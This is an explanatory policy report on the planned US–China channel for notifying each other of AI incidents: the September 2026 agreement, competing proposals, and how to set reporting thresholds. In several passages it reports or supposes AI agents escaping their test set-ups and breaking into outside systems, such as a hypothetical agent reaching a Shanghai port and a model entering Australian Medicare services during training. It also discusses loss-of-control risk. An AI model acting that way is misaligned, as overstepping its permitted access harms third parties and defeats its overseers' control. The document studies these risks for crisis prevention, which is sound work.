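# Design of US–China AI incident notification channels

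## What an AI incident channel is and what Washington and Beijing have agreed

An AI incident channel is an arrangement through which two governments tell each other about AI incidents. An AI incident is a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or hacked, causing or threatening serious harm. On 25 and 26 September 2026, at the end of Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced that they would set up such a channel. By early December neither government appeared to have published anything on how it will work, including what triggers it, who responds and how quickly.

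Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a program that works towards a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. The agent's task is to break into a dummy network, but because of a mistake in the set-up it reaches the open internet, and a few hours later it is inside the scheduling system of a container port near Shanghai. The port's staff see stolen passwords in use and files going to an American data centre. American intelligence might have done this on purpose, a criminal in a third country might have rented an American model to do it, or it might be an accident. The traces on the port's machines could look much the same in all three cases. The company may work out what happened by evening, but officials in Beijing probably cannot. Officials in Washington would have the same problem if a Chinese company's agent got into a water utility in Ohio.

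Those officials need attribution, a judgment of who caused an event and whether they meant to. This is already hard with ordinary hacking, and AI agents make it harder because an intrusion may now have no human intention behind it. If Beijing mistakes the port accident for an attack, it may retaliate against a government that did nothing, and if it mistakes an attack for an accident, it may leave the attacker in place.

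A notice is a single message that one government sends through the channel to report an incident. In the port case, the American notice might include the company's name, the time the agent got loose, the addresses it worked from, and whether the company has stopped it. The sender can use a notice to explain an event, warn of one that is still spreading, or ask for help, such as having the port block certain addresses and keep its logs.

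A notice cannot prove that the sender's account is true. Chinese investigators could check the addresses and times against the port's records, and a match would be useful, but it would show only that the sender knows the intrusion in detail, as would a government that had ordered it. A false accident claim (a notice that presents a deliberate act as a malfunction, or as someone else's work) could be word for word the same as an honest notice. An unproven notice still has some value because it commits the sender to a version of events that investigators can later test, and it gives the receiver a reason to hold off for a few hours.

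Hotlines and standing dialogues are easy to confuse with an incident channel. A hotline carries live talk or urgent messages between leaders or commanders in a crisis. It needs somebody with real authority at each end, whereas relatively junior staff can send and receive a notice. A standing dialogue is a series of regular, scheduled meetings between officials. It would be far too slow for the port case, but it is the natural place for officials to settle in advance whether a case like that calls for a notice. Press coverage of the September agreement has tended to confuse the three. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some people had likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The two governments' own phrase, "communication channel", could mean a telephone, a secure mailbox or a list of names, and there are several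 rival proposals for which to build.

Either government might also join the channel insincerely, to gain an advantage rather than reduce shared risk. Chow (2026) reported in July 2026, in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that former American officials were arguing for new AI safety talks because the talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The officials may well be right, but a Chinese official who read the article would have reason to wonder what Washington wanted from an incident channel, and an American official could fairly wonder the same about Beijing.

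### From the first talks to the Beijing summit

The two governments' talks on AI go back to November 2023, when President Joe Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their officials should discuss the technology's risks. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, describes that meeting as more preparatory than productive. The governments issued separate readouts instead of a joint statement and announced no projects or rules. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, including export controls on AI chips.

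The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation to the dialogue. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, supported by the science ministry, the main planning and industry agencies and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, the country's lead AI regulator). Geopolitechs infers that Washington wanted a specialised forum for managing AI risk, while Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as another way to support the wider relationship, much as climate talks had been. If that is right, it matters for any later channel. Officials who value a channel mostly as a sign of good relations may be quicker to let it lapse when relations sour, which is when an incident notice would matter most.

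At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people must stay in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House announcement quoted by Geopolitechs. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally endorsed this. The agreement was only a statement of principle, which gave neither side a way to check on the other and did not address what either should do when an AI system goes wrong.

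For more than a year after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration showed little interest in the AI safety dialogue, which many observers had expected him to revive. Most of the bargaining over AI concerned chips and computing power. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and on 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, told reporters that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement at that point. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, and that he wanted some but they were hard for competitors to agree on.

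Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite in May, telling CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting hold of the most powerful models. He cited the jump in ability that came with Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. In the remarks that Geopolitechs quotes, neither he nor Trump suggested that the two countries alert each other to accidents. No one signed anything, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), written a few days before the next summit.

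### The September agreement

The incident channel came out of trade talks. On 19 and 20 September 2026, just before Xi's state visit, Bessent met a Chinese team led by Vice Premier He Lifeng for the eighth round of US–China economic and trade consultations in New York. Berkowitz reports that Bessent concentrated on creating the channel at these meetings, so the push for it seems to have come from the US side.

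He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, told reporters on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, because the two sides had already met in Geneva two years earlier. In a Chinese report of the same briefing, 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, the spokesman named He Lifeng and Bessent as the two leads. He does not mention an incident channel in either report.

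Responsibility had moved from the diplomats and security officials who met in Geneva to a treasury secretary and a vice premier, who met in New York and whose business together was tariffs. That probably made a deal quicker, since the two men already met regularly and had the leaders' attention. But their relationship is little indication of whether either ministry could judge an urgent message about a runaway AI agent.

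The summit between Trump and Xi closed without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had earlier announced plans for an incident line, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a 25 September article for the Institute for Security and Technology. On 24 September, Trump said that AI would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026, drawing on Bloomberg). At the White House the same day, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026).

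Late that night the White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which mentioned the channel. The Chinese government confirmed the agreement on Saturday, 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both governments' passages, which match almost phrase for phrase.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
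|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | agreement on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

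"Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for all AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government used only "AI" in its own text. "SI incidents" appears to cover incidents with any AI, not only those with AI smarter than people. However, many specialists use "super intelligence" in that narrower sense, so an official in Beijing who received an alert about an "SI incident" could think it was rarer and more serious than the sender meant.

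The larger trouble is how short the passage is. Each government gave the channel one sentence. Berkowitz pointed out on the day that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what kinds of notification each side would give. Several more questions follow from the port case:

- **Threshold.** This is the test an incident must meet before a notice is due. Neither government has defined "incident", so the break-in at the port might count, or might count only if ships stopped moving. Near misses are also unsettled.
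- **Duty.** The governments agreed to establish a channel. They did not say that they would use it. A government that kept quiet about a serious incident would not have broken the published terms.
- **Military systems.** Neither passage includes them or rules them out.
- **People.** Somebody has to receive the notice (a duty officer, the person on shift who passes it on), and somebody has to judge what it means (technical support staff, specialists whom the duty officer can call). Neither government has named an agency for either job.
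- **Time and language.** There is no published deadline for sending a notice or for acknowledging one, and no agreed form of words.
- **Use of the information.** Nothing stops the receiving government from handing the contents to its intelligence services or its own AI companies, or from publishing them.

The AI passages in the two summit texts do not mention chip export controls, the Chinese grievance at Geneva. The commerce ministry's list of subjects for the New York round covers tariffs, the new trade and investment councils and an extension of the existing truce, but not chips. Keeping the chip dispute separate probably helped, since talks that had to settle it first might never have reached an incident line.

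Xi wanted safeguards and Trump wanted to leave AI alone. They may have been able to agree on a notification channel because it places no limit on what either country builds. Xi could present it as joint risk management, and Trump could still say he had accepted no curbs.

### What followed in November

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the channel in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarised the text the Treasury released. Bessent said the United States had begun a dialogue with China on superintelligence. He said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to set up a direct channel through which either nation could promptly alert the other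 to serious incidents involving its models.

If the summary follows his wording, this adds a little to the September sentence. The incidents have to be serious, the alert should be prompt, and "its models" suggests that each government would report on systems from its own country. That fits the port case if the American company notices its mistake and tells Washington in time. It fits poorly if the port notices first, which seems at least as likely. Chinese officials would then want to ask whether the model is American, and it is unclear whether the channel would carry questions as well as alerts.

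The channel did not yet exist at the time of the speech. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) described a risk-notification channel that the American side hoped to build with China. Two days after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still called it "proposed". Bessent wanted the two countries to have no illusions about their differences on AI, and said the purpose of the dialogue was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

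Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. According to the news agency Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, edited by Xiong (2026) for Guangming Online, Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control at all times. Trump listed farm products, energy and super intelligence as areas for more cooperation. The account does not mention the incident channel. At the summit the same day, Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). An alert line between two governments is compatible with that position, but his remarks give little sign that he was eager to add detail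 to it.

After returning to the United States, Bessent did report one new understanding. He told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to the much narrower "major military actions". Xinhua's account includes only a general statement by Xi about human control, not one specific to the military. So far, the public evidence for a military commitment is mainly Bessent's television interview.

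If the commitment is real, it would make incident notices a little easier to interpret. A government that has promised to keep a human in charge of every major military action would find it awkward to blame one on an AI malfunction, because that would mean admitting it broke the promise. It could still use that excuse for smaller operations and for any cyber operation that falls short of "major". In the same interview, Bessent referred to "dangerous" Chinese AI models that attackers were already using in cyberattacks. This raises the attribution problem again, because a model may be used outside the country where it was built.

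Relations were less friendly outside the meeting. The US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Jensen Huang had just resigned as chief executive of the chip company Nvidia over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Bessent said the allegations did not come up in the leaders' meeting.

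Neither government appears to have announced that the November round of the AI dialogue took place. It may have been held without an announcement, or the leaders may have counted their own conversation in Shenzhen. By contrast, the Chinese commerce ministry reported on 19 November that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video six days earlier. There is still no public record of a threshold, a responsible office, a response time or a starting date for the AI channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Reuters expects them to deal with tariff cuts and the trade truce, which runs out on 10 January 2027.

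## Choosing the form of the channel

Before the September agreement, researchers in both countries had proposed four main forms of incident channel: a hotline between leaders, a message centre where duty officers exchange written notices, a standing dialogue that also handles notices, and an agreement to use the existing crisis lines for AI. With each form, a different person receives the notice. In the port case, the first American message about the runaway agent might go to Xi's office, to a duty officer on the night shift, or to an official who had met the sender in person in the spring. Who receives it greatly affects what Beijing can usefully do in the next few hours.

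### A hotline between leaders

The model for the channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The two governments used it dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks, and in 1983 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called it "invaluable in major crises". Ruhl (2024) was an early advocate of an AI version, in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, written a few weeks after the Geneva talks. He wanted it to cover both military and civilian systems, and gave two scenarios. In one, an American autonomous vehicle loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants the Chinese military to know that the vehicle's behaviour is unintended. In the other, China learns that an AI built by a third country's leading lab is amassing resources on the stock markets and probing critical infrastructure, and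 the two governments may have only minutes to act together.

A hotline between leaders is the right tool when somebody has to call off a retaliation, because few people below the president can do that. A leader's word also carries more weight than an official's. The line costs little, but each call takes up a president's time and becomes a political event, so it is a poor fit for frequent incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked outside sites, and no president would call Beijing about every such case.

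If someone answers an AI hotline, the most likely failure is that the caller has no reliable information to share. In the first hour of the port case, the American president would know less than the company's engineers, and Xi would have no way to judge what he heard. A false accident claim would do the most damage on this line because it would reach the one person able to halt a response without a specialist checking it first. Investigators might later disprove the claim, but the operation could be over by then.

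Hotlines between leaders remain popular with people who worry about the fastest crises. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) covers a group of American and Chinese experts who say an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. A hotline for incidents with autonomous AI is among the proposals in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists an "AI red phone" first among five suggested outcomes for the September talks, though its purpose, sharing urgent safety concerns in real time, sounds better suited to specialists than to presidents.

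### A message centre for written notices

Washington and Moscow also have Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchange written notifications around the clock. An AI message centre would do the same. Writing suits incident notices, which consist mostly of times, addresses and model names that an interpreter could easily garble over the phone. It also gives translators a fixed form to work from and leaves a record that investigators can later compare with the evidence. A written message arrives whether or not a senior official has agreed to take a call.

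A notification centre needs permanent staff at both ends, a secure link and an agreed form for notices, all kept in working order for events that may be months apart. It fails when a notice reaches someone who cannot interpret it, or who understands it but cannot get it to a decision-maker before morning.

The most developed design of this kind comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Koh and Elmgren (2026) wrote *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* between the Beijing and Washington summits and called the design provisional. Its seven principles are that the channel should be bilateral; narrow in scope and used routinely; voluntary and for communication only; focused on risks that both countries share; formally recognised, with provisions for renewal; housed in civilian agencies; and open to later expansion. Regular exchanges when nothing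 is wrong would keep staff in practice and reveal a broken link before an emergency.

The United States and China share the risks of misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, theft by third parties, unintended effects across borders, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. Three tiers determine when the two sides use the channel and how it works in each case. The tiers draw on a distinction that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, makes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. They presumably follow the same order, from routine exchange, to notice of a particular incident, to work on containing it. Koh and Elmgren prefer "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" sounds like something a regulator demands.

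They keep attribution, intelligence exchange and arguments over AI policy out of the channel, and would send "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" elsewhere. This is a sensible way to stop every notice turning into a quarrel, but it is harder to apply during an incident. When the port finds the intruder, nobody yet knows whether the incident is adversarial, and the main reason to send a notice is to influence that judgment. An insincere counterpart could also exploit the rule by labelling an attack an accident to get gentler treatment, or by calling a real accident hostile to refuse the notice.

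A message centre also gives a dishonest government an easy way to find out what the other side knows. For example, an intelligence service that has broken into a port's systems may want to know whether anyone has noticed the break-in. It could have a notice sent about a "possible malfunction" affecting ports in the region and learn a lot from the reply. The leaders' line is far less open to this, since presidents do not call each other about unconfirmed malfunctions at ports.

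Koh and Elmgren expected American officials to worry that China would demand concessions for taking part, as it had for earlier mechanisms. They argued that neither government can use the channel as leverage if both think they need it. They pointed to the alarm in Washington over Anthropic's Mythos, and to China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Their argument has held so far, since the published texts do not tie the channel to any concession. A demand for one could still come up when the two sides negotiate the details.

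An undated memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, proposes a similar written format for a different purpose. Governments would report serious incidents within 48 hours through existing secure contact points. Each report would contain a short summary with a model card (the developer's description of the model), the nature of the failure, whether the developer has contained it, its impact and the follow-up. A joint working group of developers from both countries would then review the reports.

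The memo's stated aim is to prevent escalation, but 48 hours is too long for that. Port officials would have formed a view of the intrusion by the first evening. The system would be better at helping engineers in both countries learn from failures, as accident reporting does in aviation. The joint review is the riskiest part, because competing companies would examine each other's worst mistakes. The memo tries to address mistrust by making reports voluntary, confidential and free of penalties. That might reassure a company afraid of its own regulator, but keeping reports from the public would not stop the other side's developers from using what they read.

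In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, suggested starting smaller, with designated AI emergency contact points between the relevant agencies. These could grow into a formal crisis mechanism as the dialogue matured. Xiao's reason is an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies and universities hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI, governments hold the power to act in a crisis, and neither country has yet built the capacity to join the two.

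Xiao proposes that the mechanism cover major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, significant cyber events that involve AI, large failures in critical infrastructure, and notice of vulnerabilities in AI systems. Although this scope is broad, the mechanism could begin as a list of named contacts. The great advantage of a list is that the two governments could exchange it within weeks. But contacts change jobs and are not always on duty, and an official who has no standing permission to talk to a foreign government may spend the first hours of an incident asking for it.

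### A standing dialogue with notices attached

The other IAPS proposal puts meetings at the centre. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published in September 2026, recommended a permanent body with four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents
- routine sharing of information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules
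- setting up procedures for incident notices
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, much as in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the cabinet-level talks the two countries held until 2016. Subgroups would include technical officials and industry and cybersecurity specialists, both military and civilian. The structure would start in phases.

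A regular dialogue does more than any other form of channel to make notices understandable. Officials who have argued for a year about what "contained" means will read the word the same way in an emergency, and they can ask at later meetings whether the account they received was true. The prospect of those questions also gives an insincere government some reason not to send a false notice.

It is also the most expensive form and the most likely to be delayed. If the phases follow the order of the list, notices have to wait for shared definitions, which could take years. Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, warned that the two governments may mean different things by the same words. When Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may have meant protecting users, or protecting China's technology against foreign threats. It is also unclear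 who would run the channel. No institution in Washington is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or risk diplomacy with China, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, and Beijing has a similar problem.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a July commentary for the Brookings Institution, proposed regular meetings between technical experts from key agencies. The experts would share methods for testing models and reducing risks in a few areas, such as cyberattacks, weapons and reliability. The two sides would not trade concessions, and the talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China's open-source developers. MacCarthy and Schonander considered this more realistic than proposals by Chris McGuire, a former Biden official,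 and the analyst Paul Triolo. McGuire wanted agreements that would constrain AI development, mostly in China, while Triolo wanted a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft.

The Brookings version mentions incident notices almost in passing, as a possible commitment to get in touch between meetings when something urgent happens. This could work quite well while the same few people hold the jobs and trust each other, but it doesn't cover cases where the experts are asleep, have changed jobs, or need permission to call. The September agreement, with its separate channel, goes further on paper but stops well short of Triolo's red lines.

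MacCarthy and Schonander also attribute the failure at Geneva in 2024 to mismatched delegations rather than to the two sides' aims, which others blame. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talk drifted to politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to pair senior officials with specialists. This is good advice, but an insincere counterpart would welcome it too, because specialists explaining how they test and contain their models would be the best opportunity to gather intelligence in any of these designs. Both sides would at least share that risk.

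Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and six people involved in unofficial AI safety talks, how likely a dialogue on each of twelve subjects was to be productive. The former officials gave only two subjects better than even odds: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly all of them. With only thirteen respondents, all from one diplomat's contacts, the poll cannot settle how much such talks can achieve.

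### The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as a model

Godek and Elmgren base their dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which the American and Chinese defence ministries signed in January 1998 to make encounters between their ships and aircraft safer. They argue that the MMCA shows the two countries can sustain a dialogue on shared risks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part.

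The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) sets up annual meetings, working groups, and special meetings on particular concerns, but it contains no rules of conduct and no emergency line. It has kept officers in touch, with interruptions. The longest recent break followed the August 2022 visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, when Beijing cancelled the MMCA meetings along with several other dialogues. Talks resumed in Honolulu in April 2024, the first since December 2021, according to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOVWorld. The gap of more than two years included the weeks in early 2023 when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. The two militaries met again in Shanghai in April 2025, in the same week that Trump announced sweeping tariffs, which is a point in favour of the regular-meeting model.

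The MMCA's record of settling anything is thinner. The agreement was three years old when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001. Diplomats spent eleven days negotiating the release of the American crew, and the special MMCA meeting on avoiding such collisions took place only in September. In 2014 the two defense ministries set out their rules for encounters at sea and in the air in a separate memorandum. SpaceWar reported that in September 2025 Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, was still complaining in Beijing that the two sides' ships and planes came "entirely too close to one another".

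One reason is that many of these encounters are deliberate. Chinese pilots fly close to American surveillance planes because Beijing objects to the surveillance, and American commanders keep sending the planes because they consider the flights lawful. A safety forum cannot resolve this dispute, since each government thinks the other's policy is the hazard. Something similar could happen with AI if Chinese officials used every review to blame reckless American labs and American officials used it to complain that Chinese companies copy their models.

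The evidence also differs. After a close call at sea, both militaries usually have their own radar tracks or video. In the port case, the American company holds the agent's logs and the Chinese port holds the traces on its machines, and neither has much reason to share them. So the MMCA is decent evidence that a review forum can resume after a break, but it doesn't support making notices depend on one. If Beijing or Washington can stop the notices by cancelling a meeting, they will probably be stopped when they are needed.

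### Where the proposals differ

The two governments can combine these forms. The harder disagreements are over how to set the channel up.

| Proposal | Line | Host or scope | Duty to notify | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhl | new, or AI added to existing hotlines | military and civilian AI | written agreement | two |
| Koh and Elmgren | new | civilian agencies | voluntary | two, perhaps more later |
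| Godek and Elmgren | notices set up by a standing dialogue; defence lines adapted | both, in subgroups | procedures to be agreed | two |
| *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* | existing contact points | national AI safety institutes | voluntary, within 48 hours | two, then an international body |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | regular meetings, with urgent contact between them | technical experts from key agencies | no formal commitments | two, perhaps a network later |
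| Xiao | named contact points | relevant agencies | not specified | two |

The cheapest option is to use the lines the United States and China already have. The two presidents have had a secure phone link since 1998, and the two militaries have had their own line since 2008. Ruhl's second suggestion was an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement", modelled on the 1971 deal in which Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear accidents. The two governments would agree to raise AI incidents on their existing lines, and they could sign such an agreement immediately.

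Koh and Elmgren say the old lines lack speed, expertise, agreed procedures, and resilience to political quarrels. The military line needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and nobody who answers either line would know what it means for an AI agent to leave its test environment. A new channel can fix both problems. Resilience is harder to achieve, because a government that ignores calls on an old line to show displeasure can ignore a new one for the same reason. Ruhl concedes that Beijing has ignored crisis lines before, but thinks this is a reason to build the habit of using them. A new technical channel could benefit from being obscure, because a government is less tempted to publicly suspend a little-known mailbox run by specialists than a famous phone line.

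**Civilian or military.** Koh and Elmgren want civilian agencies in charge because military contacts are among the first to be cut off in a political dispute, as the MMCA's history shows. The channel seems to be moving toward civilian control anyway, since it came out of trade talks. The September summit addressed military communications separately, through a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press).

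The drawback of a civilian channel is that some of the most dangerous incidents would involve military systems, and a civilian duty officer may not know that the system exists or be free to discuss it. Roughly the same concern underlies *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which argues that measures could help prevent military AI accidents without unrealistic limits on innovation. Godek and Elmgren would divide the work by domain. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones and ships, while subgroups of the new dialogue would cover both military and civilian cybersecurity.

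Separating military and civilian channels is reasonable, but nothing marks a hacking agent found in a port's computers as military or civilian, and a state that sent one on purpose would naturally report it through the civilian channel. A partial fix is for the civilian centre to accept any notice and for each government to pass military ones on internally. The receiver should then not treat the choice of channel as evidence of who was behind the incident.

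**Voluntary or binding.** Most of the proposals avoid a legal duty to notify, and MacCarthy and Schonander oppose a treaty outright. Trump's stated wish to leave AI where it is also makes a binding duty unlikely. Ruhl also proposed that each side announce major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems, as the 1971 agreement required for some missile launches. He noted that American companies already had to tell their own government about large training runs, but in January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order that required this.

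The weakness of a voluntary channel is that the other side can learn nothing from silence. If Washington sends no notice about the port, Beijing cannot tell whether American officials know nothing, are still checking, or prefer not to say. A binding duty would make silence more informative, but mainly from a government that usually keeps its word. An insincere government would secretly break the duty while holding the other side to it. Kimmel cites the 2015 promise by Xi and President Barack Obama that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The agreement soon broke down, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

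Whether a country kept that promise depended on its motive, but a duty to notify can rest on facts that investigators can sometimes check, such as whether an AI system run from one country has entered a network in the other. A smaller commitment, to acknowledge every notice within a set time, would be even easier to police, because the sender would know immediately whether the other side had kept it. Acknowledging a notice also reveals nothing about the receiver's AI.

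Koh and Elmgren limit the channel to the two leading AI powers because every extra member slows agreement and adds its own political concerns. This seems right for the urgent line. MacCarthy and Schonander imagine the talks growing into a wider network of regulators, and the undated memo expresses hope for an international AI safety body. China was not among the first members of the existing network of national AI safety institutes, which launched in November 2024.

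Incidents will also affect other countries. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during internal training and evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. A US–China channel would not have helped the officials in Canberra, who most needed to know. If the affected country had been one that both powers court, such as Indonesia, each government might have wanted to warn it first and blame the other. Washington and Beijing could agree in advance that either may pass a notice on to the affected country. Otherwise they would have to settle the question during the first such case, probably badly.

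## Deciding which incidents to report

When Bessent described the proposed channel to reporters in New York on 20 September, he tied it to national security, but two reports worded his threshold slightly differently. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) refers to AI incidents serious enough to qualify as national security events. *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (Sedensky, 2026) refers to incidents that "could affect national security". The break-in at the port could affect China's national security from the first minute, but with every crane still working, two ministries could argue for days about whether it already qualifies as a national security event.

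Both wordings also let each government decide what its national security covers, and for Beijing it covers political stability. China's spy chief warned in September that AI could fuel "cognitive" warfare against the government, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). On that view, an American chatbot that spreads criticism of the Communist Party might be a security incident, but Washington would not accept that classification. In the United States, calling something a national security event tends to bring in intelligence agencies and secrecy rules, which slow down any notice to a foreign government.

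"National security" is too vague a criterion for a duty officer deciding whether to report an incident, who needs something closer to a checklist. According to the Asia Society paper, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" if there are no agencies that can define thresholds.

### The IAPS definition, clause by clause

Koh and Elmgren's definition, written for IAPS, is the most carefully worded so far. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property, so that an urgent, large-scale response is needed.

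The term "discrete event" excludes slow problems, such as a model whose accuracy slips over several months. That is mostly sensible, since engineers can deal with those during normal working hours. But it also excludes harm that only shows up across many small events. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* compares the reporting rules in the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, with a test of its own. It concludes that rules built around single incidents risk missing large-scale manipulation.

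Loss of control also fits the clause badly. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, who presented the problem to Chinese counterparts in Shanghai and Beijing in April, describe it in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) as the risk that AI systems become too autonomous and capable for people to oversee and correct reliably. This could happen gradually, without a specific date. Kelly suggests watching for early-warning signs, as intelligence analysts do. The two countries would have to share those signs at regular meetings, because a definition based on events would not cover them.

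The four causes are broad, and "misuse" is the broadest. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes hackers with apparent links to Russian intelligence who used Claude at every stage of their work, from researching targets to sorting stolen data. If all hacking with AI help counts as misuse, most serious hacking will soon count. Gomez and Machado start by asking whether AI was a causal factor at all. A duty officer could use a cruder test and ask whether the incident would have happened in much the same way without the AI.

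The word "endangers" in the clause on life and property is useful because it lets an incident qualify before any harm occurs. But the agent in the port has taken passwords and files, and it is unclear whether files count as property. An agent that read a foreign ministry's email would endanger neither life nor property, yet it would be far more likely than a warehouse fire to provoke retaliation. Nothing in the definition covers the danger of a misunderstanding, even though Koh and Elmgren give misinterpretation and escalation as reasons for having a channel.

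The last clause measures an event by the scale of the response it needs, which the sender often cannot see. If the American company shuts its agent down in two minutes, the port may still spend a week rebuilding its systems. An insincere counterpart can also avoid reporting an incident by claiming that a few engineers dealt with it, so the response was not "large-scale."

The definition also does not require cross-border effects, although Koh and Elmgren list unintended ones among the risks the channel should cover. For example, a software fault that sent a fleet of driverless taxis into traffic in Phoenix could meet every clause and still not concern China.

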